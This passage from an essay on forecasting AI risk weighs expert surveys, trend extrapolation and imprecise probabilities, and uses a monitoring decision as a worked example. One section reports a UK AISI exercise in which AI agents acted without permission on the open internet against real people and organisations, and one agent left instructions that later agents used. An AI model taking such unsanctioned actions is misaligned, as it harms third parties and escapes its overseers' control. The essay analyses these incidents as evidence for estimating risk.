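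Another LEAP question used analogy openly. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a probability of 35 per cent to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. The precedents help people understand the levels, but they don't determine the percentages. An expert can give level 8 the highest probability without thinking that AI will spread as electricity did.

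The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives trends a larger role. Over 100 experts helped to produce it; Kapoor belonged to its writing group and Narayanan advised it. According to the report, AI systems could succeed about 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and the length of the tasks they could complete at that rate had been doubling every seven months. If this continued, systems would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030.

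Extending a trend is also a kind of analogy, from one period to the next, and it needs a reason to think that what drove progress will keep driving it. In this case, progress outpaced the trend. In May 2026 METR, the research organisation that tracks this measure, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. At the old rate, getting there from 30 minutes would have taken about eighteen months. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel to predict the figure for the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours.

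Forecasts of losses from cybercrime combine trend and judgement. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Both figures are below the trend, so the experts must have expected growth to slow.

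Catastrophes have no such trend to adjust. Experts in the same survey estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Other experts gave much more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to the University of Queensland's summary (2026), 18 of the 24 are more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. Here a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so it includes events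 far smaller than those in the LEAP question. The figures are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if they were independent, but could be as low as 10 per cent if they all depended on the same cause.

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control and report only that expert opinion varies greatly. For AI progress up to 2030, they present four scenarios that they call plausible, each with a precedent. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. It might continue steadily, like the growth of computing power on chips, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did after new methods arrived.

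These precedents are more useful as a guide to what to investigate than as a source of probabilities. Counting them would give each scenario a probability of one quarter, but a fifth precedent would change that figure. Practical limits stopped aircraft from getting faster, so that precedent becomes relevant if AI developers meet a comparable limit, for example in the supply of data or energy.

### What 122 test runs can tell us

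Direct evidence about AI systems can reduce the need for precedents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which AI agents, which can carry out many steps on their own, tried to solve a difficult cybersecurity problem. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted without permission on the open internet, targeting real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

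Suppose an evaluator wants the probability that an agent will do something similar in the next run. She also has an invented set of 1,000 tests of older systems, five of which went wrong in this way. The new tests are the target and the old ones the source. With every a equal to 1, Huttegger's rule gives

$$\frac{10 + 5b + 1}{122 + 1000b + 2}$$

where the analogy parameter b is the weight of an old test relative to a new one. The table also shows what she would have predicted before any new tests, and after ten times as many with the same rate of failure.

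| b | No new tests | 10 failures in 122 | 100 failures in 1,220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.8% |

Without new tests, the highest prediction is more than eighty times the lowest. After 122 tests it is about six times the lowest, and after 1,220 it is less than twice the lowest. The evaluator still has to choose b, but her choice matters less as the target's own record grows. No such record exists for human extinction, and we cannot wait for one.

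Even the 8.9 per cent figure, which ignores the old tests, depends on treating all 122 runs as exchangeable. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and five other models for the remaining 44. Nine of the affected runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved Sol. An evaluator who knows which model is next should not use 8.9 per cent, because separate counts for each group give the next run a probability of being affected of 22 per cent for Mythos 5, 5 per cent for Sol and 2 per cent for the others.

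The order of the runs also mattered, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. One affected run could therefore make another more likely, as in Huttegger's urns, but only among later runs. AISI says the unsanctioned actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. If we counted the ten affected runs as two independent events, one for each model, the prediction would fall from 8.9 to 2.6 per cent.

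The tests also differed from ordinary use in other ways. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the problem appear solvable only by going beyond the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

We might express this difference by making ordinary use the target and giving the test runs a small b. With no record of ordinary use and every a equal to 1, the probability of unsanctioned action in an ordinary run is 14 per cent if b is 0.1, and 34 per cent if b is 0.01. The less relevant we think the tests are, the higher the probability, because it moves back towards the 50 per cent that the a's imply. Nobody believes that half of all ordinary runs involve unsanctioned action. An evaluator who wants a sensible answer has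 to choose different a's for ordinary use, and she can't work out which from the tests. She would do better to collect records of ordinary use, or to repeat the tests with the filters on and the internet closed to see how the rate changes.

### One number or a set of them

Suppose the evaluator must decide whether to pay for live monitoring of the next test run. Monitoring costs £100 and would prevent any damage. Without it, an unsanctioned action would cost £5,000 on average. If she cares only about average cost, monitoring is worth the money when the probability of such an action is above 2 per cent.

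A Bayesian in de Finetti's tradition would give one number. If she judges that b is 0.1, her probability is 5.1 per cent, the expected damage is £255 and she should pay the £100. If she judged b to be 1, her probability would be 1.4 per cent and she would keep the money. A single number always yields a decision, and it lets her compare this risk with others and score her forecast once she knows the result. But if she reports only "5.1 per cent", nobody can tell that her decision depended on b.

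The loss of information can be much greater for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual scoring rules assume a forecaster has one exact probability in mind. If she gives equal weight to one in a million and 2 per cent, her best expected score comes from reporting the average, about 1 per cent. That report looks the same as one from someone with good evidence for 1 per cent.

Those who use imprecise probability represent an opinion by a set of probability functions, update each one by Bayes's theorem and report the lowest and highest results. An evaluator with no reason to prefer any b between 0 and 1 would report 1.4 to 8.9 per cent, and the width of that range shows how much her answer depends on b. This method would suit the car buyer who had one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. Norton thinks such sets fail to represent complete ignorance, but the evaluator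 isn't completely ignorant.

The range also depends on arbitrary inputs. Suppose she sets the old tests aside and adds two imaginary runs to the 122 real ones, dividing them between the two outcomes in every possible way. Before the tests, the probability of unsanctioned action could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Afterwards it lies between 10/124 and 12/124, or 8.1 and 9.7 per cent. With a hundred imaginary runs, it would lie between 4.5 and 50 per cent. If she set no limit on the number of imaginary runs, no amount of evidence would narrow the range. So she still has to make a judgement that the evidence doesn't supply, although a less exact one.

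A range of probabilities may also leave the decision unsettled. The break-even figure of 2 per cent falls within the range of 1.4 to 8.9 per cent, so some probabilities in the set favour monitoring and others don't. She could prepare for the worst and pay for monitoring, but that rule reflects her caution and adds no evidence. If an unsanctioned action cost £10,000, the break-even figure would be 1 per cent and every probability in the set would favour monitoring, so there would be no need to argue about b.

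The spread of opinion in a survey is not a set of this kind. The experts' range of 0.25 to 12 per cent for extinction covers the middle half of one group's estimates. The evidence might allow a wider or narrower range, and a group whose members share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong.

### A stated condition, or no number

The evaluator could instead make the probability conditional on the facts it depends on. She could say, "If the next run uses Mythos 5 under the same conditions, and the agent finds nothing that earlier agents left behind, the probability is about 20 per cent." This comes close to what Norton asks for, because the condition names the facts that would make the earlier runs a good guide, and so she knows what to check. Norton would still ask whether those facts warrant a probability at all, since nine affected runs, some of which may have influenced one another,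 are weak grounds for one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for slow and rapid progress are also conditional, but on a scenario. The rapid-progress scenario doesn't explain why the probability of catastrophe should be 10 per cent, so the number remains a judgement. A fact of analogy would have to include more, for instance that AI systems in such a world would compete with people for the same resources and that nobody could stop them. Even then, people might disagree about how often such competition ends in disaster.

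Someone who has to act before she knows whether the condition holds also needs a probability for the condition. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a probability of 30 per cent, the overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 per cent. A Bayesian would make this calculation, while a follower of Norton would leave the two conditional figures separate.

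The condition should also say what people do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that we can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. For AI there is no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy. The experts in Noetel's study estimated harms "if no action is taken", but it is hard to say which of the companies' existing practices count as action.

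Finally, one can decline to give a number. Norton would do so wherever no facts warrant a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments do so when considering the risk of extinction. Bartha's theory would let someone say that an analogy makes a danger plausible enough to investigate. Officials can still prepare for several scenarios and rank options without measuring them. AISI, for example, did not estimate how likely another incident was before deciding to monitor its tests as they run and to allow internet access only where somebody has justified it.

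This works well for cheap precautions. It is harder when a precaution is expensive, because people who refuse to give a probability still have to decide how much to spend, and others can't easily see what they assumed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about probability, though it has no figure, and it needs evidence just as a forecast of 10 per cent does.

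They advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Another reader replied that the policies should also help on balance if the risk is high. Governments can adopt a policy that passes both tests without agreeing on a probability. But a temporary halt to the development of the most powerful systems might be well justified if the risk is 10 per cent and not if it is one in a million, so officials deciding on a halt must ask which figure is nearer the truth.
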